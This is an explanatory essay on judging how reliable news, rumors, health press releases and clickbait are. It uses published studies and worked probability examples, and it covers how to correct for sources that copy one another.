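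*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) disputes the broader claim that people defer too readily to whoever is talking. Mercier argues, as do Sperber and colleagues, that humans should have evolved some vigilance, because a species so easily misled would have stopped listening. The paper reviews supposed successes of mass persuasion, including propaganda, advertising and political campaigns, and finds that most changed few minds. When people do accept a false message, Mercier thinks it is usually because the message fits what they already believed.

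The two sides are partly discussing different things. One is concerned with beliefs that form automatically, which do little harm if they disappear a second later, while Mercier's evidence concerns what people end up believing and doing. But if falsehoods succeed because they fit existing beliefs, vigilance will protect people least where they are already mistaken. The simulated agents that judged sources by agreement with their own beliefs had the same weakness.

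The largest body of evidence on news supports Mercier more than the alarmists. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. Participants also erred toward doubt, since they were somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

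The second result depends partly on how researchers ask the question. It was 0.51 in studies that used a four-point scale and close to zero in those that used a seven-point scale. Both results come from studies that asked people to judge accuracy, which people reading a news feed are not asked to do. The false stories were ones that fact-checkers had already picked out and debunked, so they may be easier to spot than ordinary careless reporting.

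Pfänder and Altay found that participants were much more skeptical of news that favored the other political side, by 0.78 standard deviations, but found no significant change in how well they separated true news from false. Their belief in true and false stories fell by similar amounts, and they still rated the true ones as clearly more accurate.

People were no better at telling true stories from false ones in studies that displayed the source than in studies that did not. The comparison is loose, because the studies also differed in other ways. An outlet's name may also add little when the headline is already absurd, or when the reader has never heard of the outlet and so needs someone else's opinion of it.

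### Ratings of news sites

Several organizations publish quality ratings of news sites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly, which suggests that they don't only reflect individual raters' politics. The paper then combined the six sets into a single score for each of 11,520 sites, using statistical estimates where a rater had not covered a site.

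Agreement among experts is reassuring, but it does not prove that their ratings are accurate. Raters could share a blind spot, and some give credit for practices such as publishing corrections, which ought to go with accuracy but are not the same thing. A rating can also show that one site is better than another without showing how often either would print a false story, so it is not a likelihood ratio.

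Ordinary people rank news sources much as experts do when their answers are averaged. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked two groups of Americans (1,010 and 970 people) how much they trusted 60 news sources, which included mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites and sites that published blatantly false stories. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but still trusted them more than the other two kinds.

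An average can be this accurate even when the individual judgments are not, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The choice of sites also helped, because they ranged from mainstream newspapers to fabricated news. A crowd can reach a high correlation on such a range without being able to tell which of two decent newspapers is better.

Much of the crowd's success also came from people who did not know the sites. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from participants unfamiliar with a source, the crowd did far worse. People tend to distrust names they do not recognize, and most sites that invent news are obscure, so unfamiliarity is a useful warning on average. But a national crowd will also give a good local paper or specialist newsletter a low score because it is little known. Someone looking for information that appears nowhere else will often run into this problem.

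### Lateral reading

A reader can check an unrated site by lateral reading, which means leaving a page soon after arriving and searching for what others say about it, usually in new browser tabs. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as the strategy that professional fact-checkers use.

The term "lateral reading" comes from Wineburg and McGrew (2019). For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, they watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students mostly read down the page, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers left the page after a glance and reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

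In one task, fact-checkers and students compared articles from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the profession's main body in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The two organizations have similar names and professional-looking sites. All the fact-checkers judged the academy more reliable, while most of the students preferred the college. Reading the two pages carefully helped little because each organization had written its own description. A short search for the college's name brings up the split.

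Historians did poorly even though they are trained to ask who wrote a document and why. A likely reason is that archives have usually already done some sorting, and the documents in them were not designed to rank well in a search or to look respectable to a stranger. The samples were small, and checking websites is the fact-checkers' job, so the comparison cannot show how much an ordinary reader would gain from copying their methods.

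AI systems can help with searching, but in 2025 they were still weak at deciding what to look for. Zhang helped run a shared test in which assessors researched news articles on the open web and listed the questions a careful reader should ask, weighted by importance. The best system covered only about a third of the weighted questions on average. Once a system had a good question, finding documents was no longer the main difficulty.

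### When searching makes things worse

Checking a story online can also make people's judgments less accurate. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, and some people were encouraged to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe false stories. In the first experiment, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

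In one experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's search results. The effect was concentrated among those who got low-quality results. A false story may be days old before anyone reliable writes about it, and until then a search mostly finds the sites that are spreading it. Google blamed the same kind of data void for its answer about eating rocks. People who copied the headline into the search box were more likely to get low-quality results, because the sites that repeat a story also repeat its wording.

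A reader who finds the same story on a second site can overestimate how strongly this supports it. Suppose she thinks a story is 20% likely, searches for it and finds another site reporting the same thing. She assumes this would happen for 80% of true stories but only 10% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises her belief to 67%. If it would actually happen for 80% of true stories and 50% of false ones, the ratio is only 1.6, and her belief should rise only to 29%.

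Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sites, while its effect on true stories from mainstream sites was inconsistent. So to some extent, searching made stories from low-quality sites more believable whether or not they were true, which is no more useful than distrusting all of them. This differs from simply making people worse at judging news.

These results are compatible with Wineburg and McGrew's. Their fact-checkers mainly asked who was behind a website, and critics and reporters will have written about an organization that has existed for years. Aslett's participants asked whether a particular new story was true, when there might be nothing reliable to find about it. The fact-checkers also looked over a page of search results before choosing what to open. A reader who finds only unfamiliar sites repeating a story would therefore do better to search for the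 sites' names than for more copies of the story. If that search turns up nothing, she has learned very little and should roughly keep her original belief.

### Good sites and misleading stories

Even an accurate rating describes only a site's average, and the next story may be far from average. Suppose a site publishes 100 stories, of which 90 are routine and all true, and the other 10 are about scandals and half of them are false. The site is 95% accurate overall, but its next scandal story has only a 50% chance of being true.

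A story can also be true in every detail and leave readers with a false belief. In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune, a mainstream newspaper, ran a story whose headline said a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. Nearly 55 million people saw it on Facebook. The death was real, and officials were investigating it. But when millions of people receive a vaccine, some will die within two weeks from other causes, and a newspaper may well report one of those deaths. The story was therefore almost as likely to appear if the vaccine was safe as if it was dangerous, so it should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of the vaccine.

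In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links had affected Americans' intention to get vaccinated. They tested vaccine-related items on 18,725 people, then used the results, crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the links' effects. Content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation was more harmful per view, but relatively few people saw it. The researchers estimate that unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as flagged content did.

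The estimate concerns what people intended to do, and it covers all unflagged content, only part of which came from the established press. It isn't a reason to stop avoiding bad sites, since their stories did more damage per reader. But a filter that blocked every low-rated site would have let the doctor's story through. To catch it, a reader has to ask what the reported fact implies, which she can't learn from the publisher's name.

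The signals below differ in what they measure and how well they work. The signal in the first row comes closest to measuring accuracy, but it is also the hardest to obtain for most sites.

| Signal | Evidence | Cost to check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of settled claims | Four-year-olds already use one (Pasquini and colleagues) | High, as it takes many settled claims | Too few cases, or an average that hides weak subjects |
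| Expert or official name | Raises perceived credibility by 0.41 standard deviations (Cao and colleagues) | Seconds | The expert speaks outside her field, or the reader later loses track of who made the claim |
| Likes and other social cues | Raise perceived credibility by 0.19 standard deviations (Cao and colleagues) | None | Popular posts may be entertaining and false |
| Expert rating of the site | Six sets of ratings generally correlate highly (Lin and colleagues) | Seconds, if the site has a rating | Misses misleading stories on good sites |
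| Politically balanced crowd rating | Correlation of 0.90 with fact-checkers (Pennycook and Rand) | Low for the reader, but someone must run the survey | Marks down good sites that few people know |
| Lateral reading about the publisher | Fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions faster (Wineburg and McGrew) | Minutes | Nobody has written about a new or obscure publisher |
| Search for the story itself | Increased belief in false stories across five experiments (Aslett and colleagues) | Minutes | Finds only other weak sites repeating the story |

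## How often rumor, hype and clickbait are true, and how to tell

A reader who can find nothing about a publisher can still identify the type of claim. Takeover rumors, university press releases and headlines that hide their subject tend to go wrong in different ways. Researchers have counted how often rumors and press releases go wrong, and the reader can use those counts as a starting probability, then adjust it for details in the text.

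### Merger rumors in the press

Takeover rumors are unusually easy to check, because a bid either arrives or doesn't. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) traced 501 takeover rumors printed in newspapers between 2000 and 2011 back to the first article that reported each one. It counted a rumor as accurate if the target company received a public bid within a year, even if the deal later collapsed. Of the 501 rumors, 167 (33.3%) were accurate.

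Stricter measures give much lower figures. A bid arrived within a month for 15.8% of the rumors, 15% named the right bidder, and only 8.4% met both conditions. But the 33.3% figure counts an article as wrong even if it correctly reported talks that then failed in private. Ahern and Sosyura reply that readers care whether a merger happens, not whether it was once discussed. That seems right for an employee or investor deciding what to do, but 33.3% is still a poor guide to how often the reporters had real information.

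A rumor that fails two times in three can still be strong evidence. If 3% of comparable companies receive a bid in a given year, and a published rumor raises one company's chance to 33%, the rumor's likelihood ratio is about 16. The reader should still expect no bid, but should consider one far more likely than before.

Newspapers were more likely to print takeover rumors about famous companies. About 15% of the rumored targets appeared on lists of the world's most valuable brands, compared with 1% of the companies that actually received bids. Rumors about famous companies were also less likely to come true. The odds of a bid were 1.65 times as high for rumored targets without a valuable brand as for those with one, and they fell by 43% for each standard deviation increase in company size. If an average-sized company without a valuable brand has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% probability of a bid,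 having a valuable brand would lower that probability to 23%. Being one standard deviation larger as well would lower it to about 15%.

Ahern and Sosyura cite a 1993 front-page story in the Seattle Times, "Could GE Buy Boeing?" GE never made a bid, but the story concerned many of the paper's readers because Boeing was a major presence in Seattle. One reader wrote in to complain that the paper had run the story only to sell copies, and that this had apparently worked, since the newspaper box outside the gate at work was empty for the first time the reader could remember.

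A takeover rumor was more likely to come true if the article gave a price, listed more possible bidders or described talks that had already begun, and much more likely if the target confirmed it. It was less likely if the article contained many words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "apparently". It made no difference whether the source was anonymous, perhaps because 92% of sources were.

Reporters who were older, had a journalism degree or specialized in the target's industry were also more accurate, while the selectiveness of their university had no effect. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal was right about 15 of 24 rumors, or 62.5%, but this was the best record among a dozen prolific reporters, so it probably owes something to luck. A newspaper's age and circulation did not predict accuracy. A reader with enough cases may therefore learn more from tracking individual writers than from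 tracking the whole paper.

Investors recognized some of these differences. On the day of publication, the target's share price rose by nearly 7% relative to the market if the rumor was accurate and by 3.0% if it was not. But the average target then lost 1.4% over the next ten days, so investors had believed the average rumor too readily. Prices rose more when the newspaper was old and widely read, and when the source was anonymous, although none of this predicted accuracy. The company's fame, the reporter's expertise and vague wording did predict accuracy, but prices did not fully reflect them. Any reader could have noticed a vague word such as "maybe", though few investors could have looked up what a reporter studied in college.

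### Rumors at work

Workplace rumors seem to be true much more often, though the figures are weak. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* reports that most are "95 percent accurate", citing a book by the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia. This could mean that 95 rumors in 100 were true, or that a typical rumor got 95% of its details right. The American Management Association's *I Heard It Through the Grapevine* repeats a figure of 80%, which its writer finds incredibly high.

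The 95% figure comes from asking employees and public relations professionals about rumors they had come across. In a related survey, DiFonzo and Bordia's *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* questioned senior communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and the heads of public relations firms. People in these jobs probably remember a layoff rumor that proved true better than those that came to nothing. Ahern and Sosyura avoided this problem by collecting rumors from an archive and then looking up what happened.

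Rumors at work are still probably fairly accurate. Bordia and DiFonzo argue in *Rumors during organizational change* that employees are good at finding out the truth when they want it and have the means to check. A rumor about job cuts affects the people passing it on, so they want to know whether it is true. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* describes a group of soldiers in the Second World War who could ask their officers whether a rumor was false, and whose rumors were highly accurate. It contrasts organizational grapevines with rumors after natural disasters, which tend to be wrong.

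People also pass on rumors to please a listener or to feel better about themselves, and those rumors are less likely to be accurate. Bordia and DiFonzo followed a division of a manufacturing company that cut its workforce by half. Employees who trusted management tended to spread rumors when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it spread them regardless. Bordia and DiFonzo conclude that the distrustful employees were no longer mainly looking for facts, and many of their comments expressed a wish for revenge. Rumors may therefore become less accurate when employees stop trusting their company.

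Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) also point out, in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, that accurate rumors tend to come with a precise source, as in "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked". The listener can judge whether John would know, and can blame him if he is wrong. False rumors more often come from "everybody" or from a well-placed friend of a friend. In March 2020, for example, many Americans received a message saying that somebody's "military friends" had just left a briefing and were warning of a two-week national quarantine, which the president never ordered.

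This kind of attribution makes a story more convincing. Altay and colleagues asked 501 people to imagine a friend telling them, for example, that a bear had escaped from the zoo, and to rate how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.43 for "a friend", 4.11 for a friend whose father worked at the zoo, and 3.33 when the zoo worker was one step further away. In a repeat with 299 people, the differences were smaller, and the difference between the first two versions could have been chance.

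When people retell such a story, they usually leave out one of the people it came through, so the zoo worker still seems two steps away after many retellings, and a listener cannot tell from the wording how many people have passed it on. A specific detail is useful only if she can check it or hold someone accountable for it, so she should ask for the father's name.

### Rumors on social media

In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) studied rumors about nine news events, including the Germanwings air crash and the siege of a Sydney café. Journalists who had followed the events picked out Twitter posts containing rumors and later judged whether each rumor was true. Of 330 sampled threads, 159 were about rumors that proved true, 68 were about false ones, and 103 were about rumors that were never resolved.

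About 70% of the resolved threads were therefore true. Depending on how many of the unresolved ones were true, the overall share could be from 48% to 79%. That range applies only to widely shared rumors, because the researchers selected posts with many retweets. The 330 threads also covered only 140 separate stories, so a popular story could count several times.

True and false rumors differed most clearly in how long they took to resolve, with a median of about two hours for true rumors and more than 14 hours for false ones. Proving that something happened is often easier than proving that it didn't, since one photograph or official statement can confirm an event. A rumor that nobody has confirmed after several hours should therefore lose credibility.

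Suppose that 70% of rumors of a certain kind turn out to be true, and that after five hours 15% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones are still unresolved. Out of 1,000 such rumors, 105 true and 210 false ones would remain unresolved. A reader who first gave one of these rumors a 70% chance of being true should now give it 33%, even if nobody has denied it. She should lower her estimate more slowly if confirmation would normally take a long time, as with an illness that a family is keeping private.

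A confident tone, cited evidence and a large following were of little use for telling true rumors from false ones. Before a rumor was resolved, the median share of posts that sounded certain was 57.5% for true rumors and 61.8% for false ones. The share that offered evidence, including links, pictures and quotations whether or not they proved anything, was 85% for true rumors and 89% for false ones. Users with many followers tended to support rumors, sound certain and link to outside evidence whether the rumor was true or false. Of the 42 users with the most followers relative to the number of accounts they followed, 38 were news organizations.

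Popularity didn't help much either. Posts supporting an unresolved rumor received by far the most retweets, and posts denying a rumor received the fewest, even when the denial was correct. True rumors got somewhat more early retweets than false ones, but the average difference was too small to help a reader judge a single post. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that readers' combined reactions are a poor way to judge a rumor while it is unresolved.

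### Choosing a starting probability for a rumor

| Setting | Share true | Who decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger rumors in newspapers | 33% | Ahern and Sosyura, from records of public bids | Treats real talks that failed as false rumors |
| Workplace rumors | 80% to 95% | Mostly people recalling their own experience (American Management Association, Rochester Institute of Technology) | Memory favors rumors that mattered |
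| Widely shared rumors in breaking news | 48% true, 21% false, 31% unresolved | Journalists working with Zubiaga and colleagues | Popular stories count more than once |

Some of the gap between these figures comes from how researchers counted. A merger rumor is a prediction, and the merger can fall through even if the rumor had a sound basis. Many breaking-news rumors are about something that has already happened, such as how many gunmen there were. If Ahern and Sosyura had counted every rumor with real talks behind it as true, their figure would have been higher by an unknown amount.

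The rest probably reflects real differences between the settings. An employee who spreads false rumors about layoffs will see the same colleagues next week, and they can check with the payroll office. Someone who posts about a distant siege has less to lose, and few readers can check. Newspapers pick the rumors that will interest the most people, and Ahern and Sosyura's results suggest they accept weaker ones about famous companies. So the claim "They're about to sell the company" might deserve an initial probability near 80% if it comes from a named colleague in the finance department, but near 20% if it appears in a newspaper article about a household name.

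Hedging is harder to interpret. In merger articles, words like "maybe" were associated with false rumors. At work, according to Bordia and DiFonzo, people who are trying to find out the truth are more likely to begin with "I am not sure about this", while those with other motives may present a rumor as fact. On Twitter, how certain a post sounded had little to do with whether the rumor was true. A likely explanation is that a business reporter has had time to check a rumor, so "maybe" suggests that checking didn't confirm it, whereas a colleague who hedges is only admitting that they haven't checked. Bordia and DiFonzo did not measure whether hedged rumors at work were true more often, so a reader shouldn't treat hedging there as a good sign in itself or hold it against the speaker.

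### Exaggeration in press releases

Hype often has a true core, so researchers measure how far a claim goes beyond the study behind it rather than whether it is true. For example, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original journal articles and with 668 news stories.

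Sumner and colleagues found that, where there was advice to compare, 40% of the press releases gave more direct advice than the journal article. Where a study had found only a correlation, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the article did. Where the research was on animals, cells or computer simulations, 36% went further than the article in applying it to people. They think these figures are probably too low, because journal articles can themselves exaggerate.

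The news stories mostly followed the press releases. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did so too, compared with 18% when it did not. For research on animals and cells, the figures were 86% and 10%. Much of the exaggeration that readers blame on journalists was therefore already in the university's press release. Someone who finds that a news story matches the press release may still not know whether the study supports the claim.

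*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. It found overstated causal claims in 27% of press releases and overstated relevance to people in 21%. News stories again tended to exaggerate in these two ways when the press releases did, but the pattern did not hold for exaggerated advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure of advice was at fault, since it would have counted a press officer's sensible warning against eating too much chocolate as exaggeration.

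Press releases from scientific journals may be a little better. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of medical news for German physicians, cites overstatement rates of 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. University press releases may also have improved since the first study. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in causal overstatement after that study. A reader could reasonably start by assuming that about one in four health press releases overstates its claim in a given respect, and that the share is higher among those that give advice.

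Careful universities may also attract careful journalists, so this evidence doesn't prove that a better press release would lead to better news. To test whether it would, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomized trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. They randomly chose some releases to receive suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment, and some to receive a suggested sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

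News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the press release's wording and 52% when they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason the differences were small is that most of the untouched press releases already had suitable wording, so the researchers had little to correct.

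Adams and colleagues also grouped the press releases by their final wording, and the gap in headlines grew to 60% against 32%. This comparison wasn't randomized, because the press offices chose the wording and may have been more careful about some studies than others. The trial is therefore weak evidence that rewriting press releases improves the news, although it quite plausibly does.

In the trial, the same share of press releases, 55%, received coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to match their wording to the evidence. The two British studies of university press releases also found no significant gain in coverage from exaggerating. Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the question isn't settled, but press officers have less reason to exaggerate than they may think.

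### From a headline to the claim a study supports

An agent can correct for hype by keeping the core of the claim and reducing its size, causal wording or scope until it fits the evidence. Consider an invented headline, "Daily glass of wine raises cancer risk by 50%, so stop now". Suppose the study followed 40,000 people aged 50 to 70 in one country. Half drank a glass of wine a day and half drank none. Over ten years, 120 of the drinkers and 80 of the others developed one type of cancer.

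The scope is the easiest part to fix. The study covered one type of cancer in one age group, so a careful reader limits the claim to that cancer and to drinkers in that age group. If the subjects had been mice, she would have to narrow the claim much further, because fewer than 10% of non-human studies ever lead to a clinical use in people, according to an estimate cited by Sumner and colleagues.

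"Raises" is also too strong. Nobody randomly assigned these people to drink or not, and the drinkers may also have smoked more. Sumner and colleagues ranked causal wording from weakest to strongest as "is associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". Earlier work described by Bratton and colleagues found that readers do not reliably distinguish the first three, so it is simpler to use two categories, one for studies that found things occurring together and another for experiments that changed one thing and observed the result. This study belongs in the first. If it had been a good randomized experiment, "raises" would have been fair, and "may raise" would have understated the finding.

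The 50% increase is correct, since 120 is one and a half times 80, but it doesn't show how common the cancer is. Over ten years, drinkers had 6 cases per 1,000 and non-drinkers had 4, a difference of 2 per 1,000. Allowing for chance, the 95% range for that difference is about 0.6 to 3.4 per 1,000.

The true difference is probably smaller still, because a study with a striking result is more likely to reach the news, and some striking results are partly luck. A reader who knows the usual size of such effects can allow for this by shrinking the estimate toward it:

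shrunken effect = reported effect × T² / (T² + E²)

Here the effect is the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, T is the typical spread of true effects around zero, and E is the study's standard error, a measure of how much its result could vary by chance. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and E is about 0.144. If T is about 0.1 for the effects of everyday foods and drinks on cancer, the formula multiplies 0.405 by 0.33 and gives 0.13, which is a 14% increase in risk, or about 0.6 extra cases per 1,000. With a T of 0.3, the increase would be 39%, so the answer depends heavily on what the reader believes about similar studies. If she has no idea what spread to expect, she can keep the estimate of 2 per 1,000 and remember that it is more likely to be too high than too low.

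The reader should discard "So stop now" because it came from the headline writer. The remaining claim is that people aged 50 to 70 in this country who drank a glass of wine a day had slightly more cases of one cancer, perhaps 2 in 1,000 over ten years, and that wine may or may not have been the reason. A reader who dismissed the whole story as hype would have missed this.

She may not be able to see the journal article. If so, missing details in the news story are a warning, for example if it gives a percentage without the number of cases or leaves out whether the subjects were people. She should also look for caveats before reading the quotations from enthusiastic scientists, since even the stem cell story that Intemann criticized contained the important ones.

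### Clickbait

The most recognizable clickbait device is withholding a detail, as in "this vegetable" or "what happened next". Clickbait also uses superlatives such as "the worst storm ever" to make an ordinary event sound exceptional, and emotional words such as "heartbreaking" to influence how readers feel before they know the facts. The Boeing story had some of the same features. Its headline was a question, and it described a company that "succumbs" to an "opportunistic" raider.

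To build a clickbait detector, researchers ask people to label many headlines. They then train a program on most of them, either by giving it features such as question marks and the word "this" or by letting a language model learn the pattern from the text, and test it on headlines it has not seen. The results depend on what the labelers were told to look for. A detector trained on the narrow definition in *Te Ahorré Un Click*, which covers only deliberately withheld information, should ignore "the worst storm ever", while one trained on a broader definition should flag it.

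Suppose the test contains 1,000 headlines, of which 200 are clickbait. The detector flags 180, and 150 of those are clickbait. Its precision, the share of flagged headlines that are clickbait, is 83%. Its recall, the share of clickbait that it caught, is 75%. Researchers often combine these in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.79 here. Accuracy, the share of all headlines classified correctly, is 92%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 80%.

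All these scores measure how well a detector agrees with people's labels for the wording of headlines, so even a perfect score would not show whether the articles are true.

There is little direct evidence that clickbait wording predicts a false article, and no well-established base rate like the one for merger rumors. A study that compares fabricated news sites with respectable newspapers may find more clickbait on the fabricated sites, but this could reflect the kind of site rather than the headline. A better test would take many articles from the same sites, have one group label the headlines, and have another check the articles without seeing those labels. Ahern and Sosyura came fairly close to this test for merger rumors, finding that vague wording predicted false rumors even among articles from the same newspaper. But the vague words they studied, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", express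 hesitation, while clickbait headlines typically sound confident.

Clickbait and falsehood may still share a cause. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Silverman, 2015) criticized how news organizations handled online rumors and viral content. A site that wants clicks quickly has a reason both to write a teasing headline and to publish without calling to check the story. If so, the headline's wording is mainly a clue to how the site works, and it adds little once the reader knows the site's track record. For example, if a site puts clickbait headlines on 50% of its true stories and 60% of its false ones, such a headline has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 and lowers belief in a story from 80% only to 77%.

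A reader can correct for a clickbait headline by judging the body of the article separately. For example, an article headlined "Popular painkiller recalled over deadly risk" might explain that a manufacturer has withdrawn one batch in one country because some boxes had the wrong dose on the label. The reader should discard the headline, write down the claim about the batch, and check what evidence supports it, such as a notice from the drug regulator. If the article relies on an unnamed insider, she should treat it as a rumor. If it presents a few mislabeled boxes as a national emergency, she should correct for the hype. An agent that can see only the headline does not have a definite claim to believe or reject, so it should read the article or leave the question open.

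The body of an article deserves more suspicion if it comes from a content farm, a site that publishes large numbers of cheap articles to earn money from advertising. Language models have made such articles cheaper to write, which could make some of the signals in the text less reliable. When a reporter in 2005 gave a takeover price, somebody had probably supplied it. A language model can easily add a plausible price, a confident tone and an expert quotation without any source. Ahern and Sosyura's findings about specific details come from human reporters between 2000 and 2011, and they may not hold for machine-written pages. A reader on an unfamiliar site should therefore give weight to a detail only after finding it in a source the article's writer did not control, such as a stock exchange filing or the regulator's list of recalls.

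## When several reports are really one

A reader who looks for a second source may find three or four that all got the story from the same place. Suppose she has read the gossip site's report that the mayor has resigned, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised her belief from 5% to 14%. She then finds the story on two other gossip sites that are just as careless. If each site got the story independently, she can multiply their ratios to get 27, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 27 to 19 and raises her belief to 59%. If the other two copied the first, she still has one report, and her belief should stay at about 14%.

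Out of 1,000 such stories, about 11 true ones and 8 false ones would appear on all three sites if the sites worked separately, because they would seldom make the same mistake. If two of the sites simply copied the first, all three would run the 30 true stories and 190 false ones that the first site prints.

### Sites that copy some of the time

Many sites mix copying with reporting of their own. Suppose the second site repeats the first site's story with probability c, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it does its own reporting, and runs the story with probability t if it is true and f if it is false. Once the first site has published, the likelihood ratio of the second site's report is

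(c + (1 − c)t) / (c + (1 − c)f)

With c = 0.5, t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, this is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so the second report raises the reader's belief only from 14% to 17%. The table shows her belief after both reports for other values of c, and for when the second source is the careful newspaper (t = 0.6, f = 0.01).

| Chance that the second source copies | Belief if it is another gossip site | Belief if it is the careful newspaper |
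|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 90% |
| 10% | 27% | 48% |
| 50% | 17% | 20% |
| 100% | 14% | 14% |

Even a little copying greatly reduces the newspaper's value as a source. If the newspaper repeats one in ten of the gossip site's stories, it will print about 11% of the false stories that the site runs, instead of 1%, and its likelihood ratio will drop from 60 to 5.9. However good its own reporting is, that ratio can never exceed 1/c, where c is the fraction of the site's stories it copies.

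When a site that sometimes copies another does not run a story, its silence is as much evidence as an independent site's would be. If the second gossip site has not run the story, it did not copy it, so c drops out of the calculation and the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The reader's belief should then fall from 14% to 7%.

Readers seldom know c. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to keep only one text from each family of related texts so that each source counts once. In the example with c = 0.5, the reader should be at 17%. The remedy leaves her at 14%, while counting both gossip sites in full would put her at 32%. The remedy is less accurate when copying is rare, but it is a sensible default for sites that plainly reuse each other's stories.

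### One root without any copying

Reports can share an evidence root, meaning the original observation or document they derive from, even if no reporter has read another's work. Suppose five careful newspapers each interview the same clerk in the mayor's office, whose word has a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they can prove that the clerk said the mayor had resigned. But the clerk is the only person who claims to know, so the reader's belief that the mayor resigned should not go above 14%.

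*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured the effect of treating reports that share a source as independent. It combined 16 reports in two ways, one that treated them all as independent and one that tracked the original source, or root, of each. When all 16 came from one root, the first method's range of likely values contained the truth only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for the second. When every report had its own root, the figure was 93% for both methods. The number of roots predicted the gap between the methods, but the number of reports did not.

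Reports from several AI agents can easily have a common origin without anyone noticing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model, document collection or tool may provide much less information than their three separate messages suggest. Asking three AI assistants about the mayor is therefore a poor check if they all search the same pages.

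### How shared mistakes reveal copying

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines among the false stories that spread across the web. Sites often copy without giving credit, so a reader who suspects copying has to infer it from what the sites have in common.

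Shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared truths, as Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava showed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two good independent sources will often agree but rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that sources working alone are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources will give the same wrong answer once in 2,500 questions (0.2 × 0.2 / 100). If one copies from the other, they will give the same wrong answer about 16% of the time.

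Under these assumptions, each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared true claim by 1.2, and each disagreement by 0.2. If two sites agree on ten true claims and disagree on one, a reader who first thought there was a 20% chance of copying should raise her estimate to 24%. If one of the ten shared claims were false, she should raise it to 99%.

The factor of 400 holds only if errors are rare and varied. If half of all mistakes on a question are the same mistake, such as an out-of-date address, two sites sharing it raises the odds of copying by a factor of only about 8. For a yes-or-no claim, there is only one way to be wrong, so the factor is about 4. If two sites both wrongly say the mayor resigned, that is therefore weak evidence of copying. If both also misspell her deputy's name in the same way, one of them has almost certainly copied.

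Publication dates usually show who copied whom. When they don't, Dong and colleagues compare each source's accuracy on the shared items with its accuracy elsewhere. A site that is right 90% of the time on the items it shares with another site, and 50% of the time on everything else, probably copied the shared items.

### Estimating the truth and the sources together

A reader can't spot shared errors without knowing which answers are wrong, and she may need to know which sources copy to work that out. Dong and colleagues guess roughly at both, then improve each guess in turn. In their example, five sources list where five database researchers work. Only Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 added another mistake.

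| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
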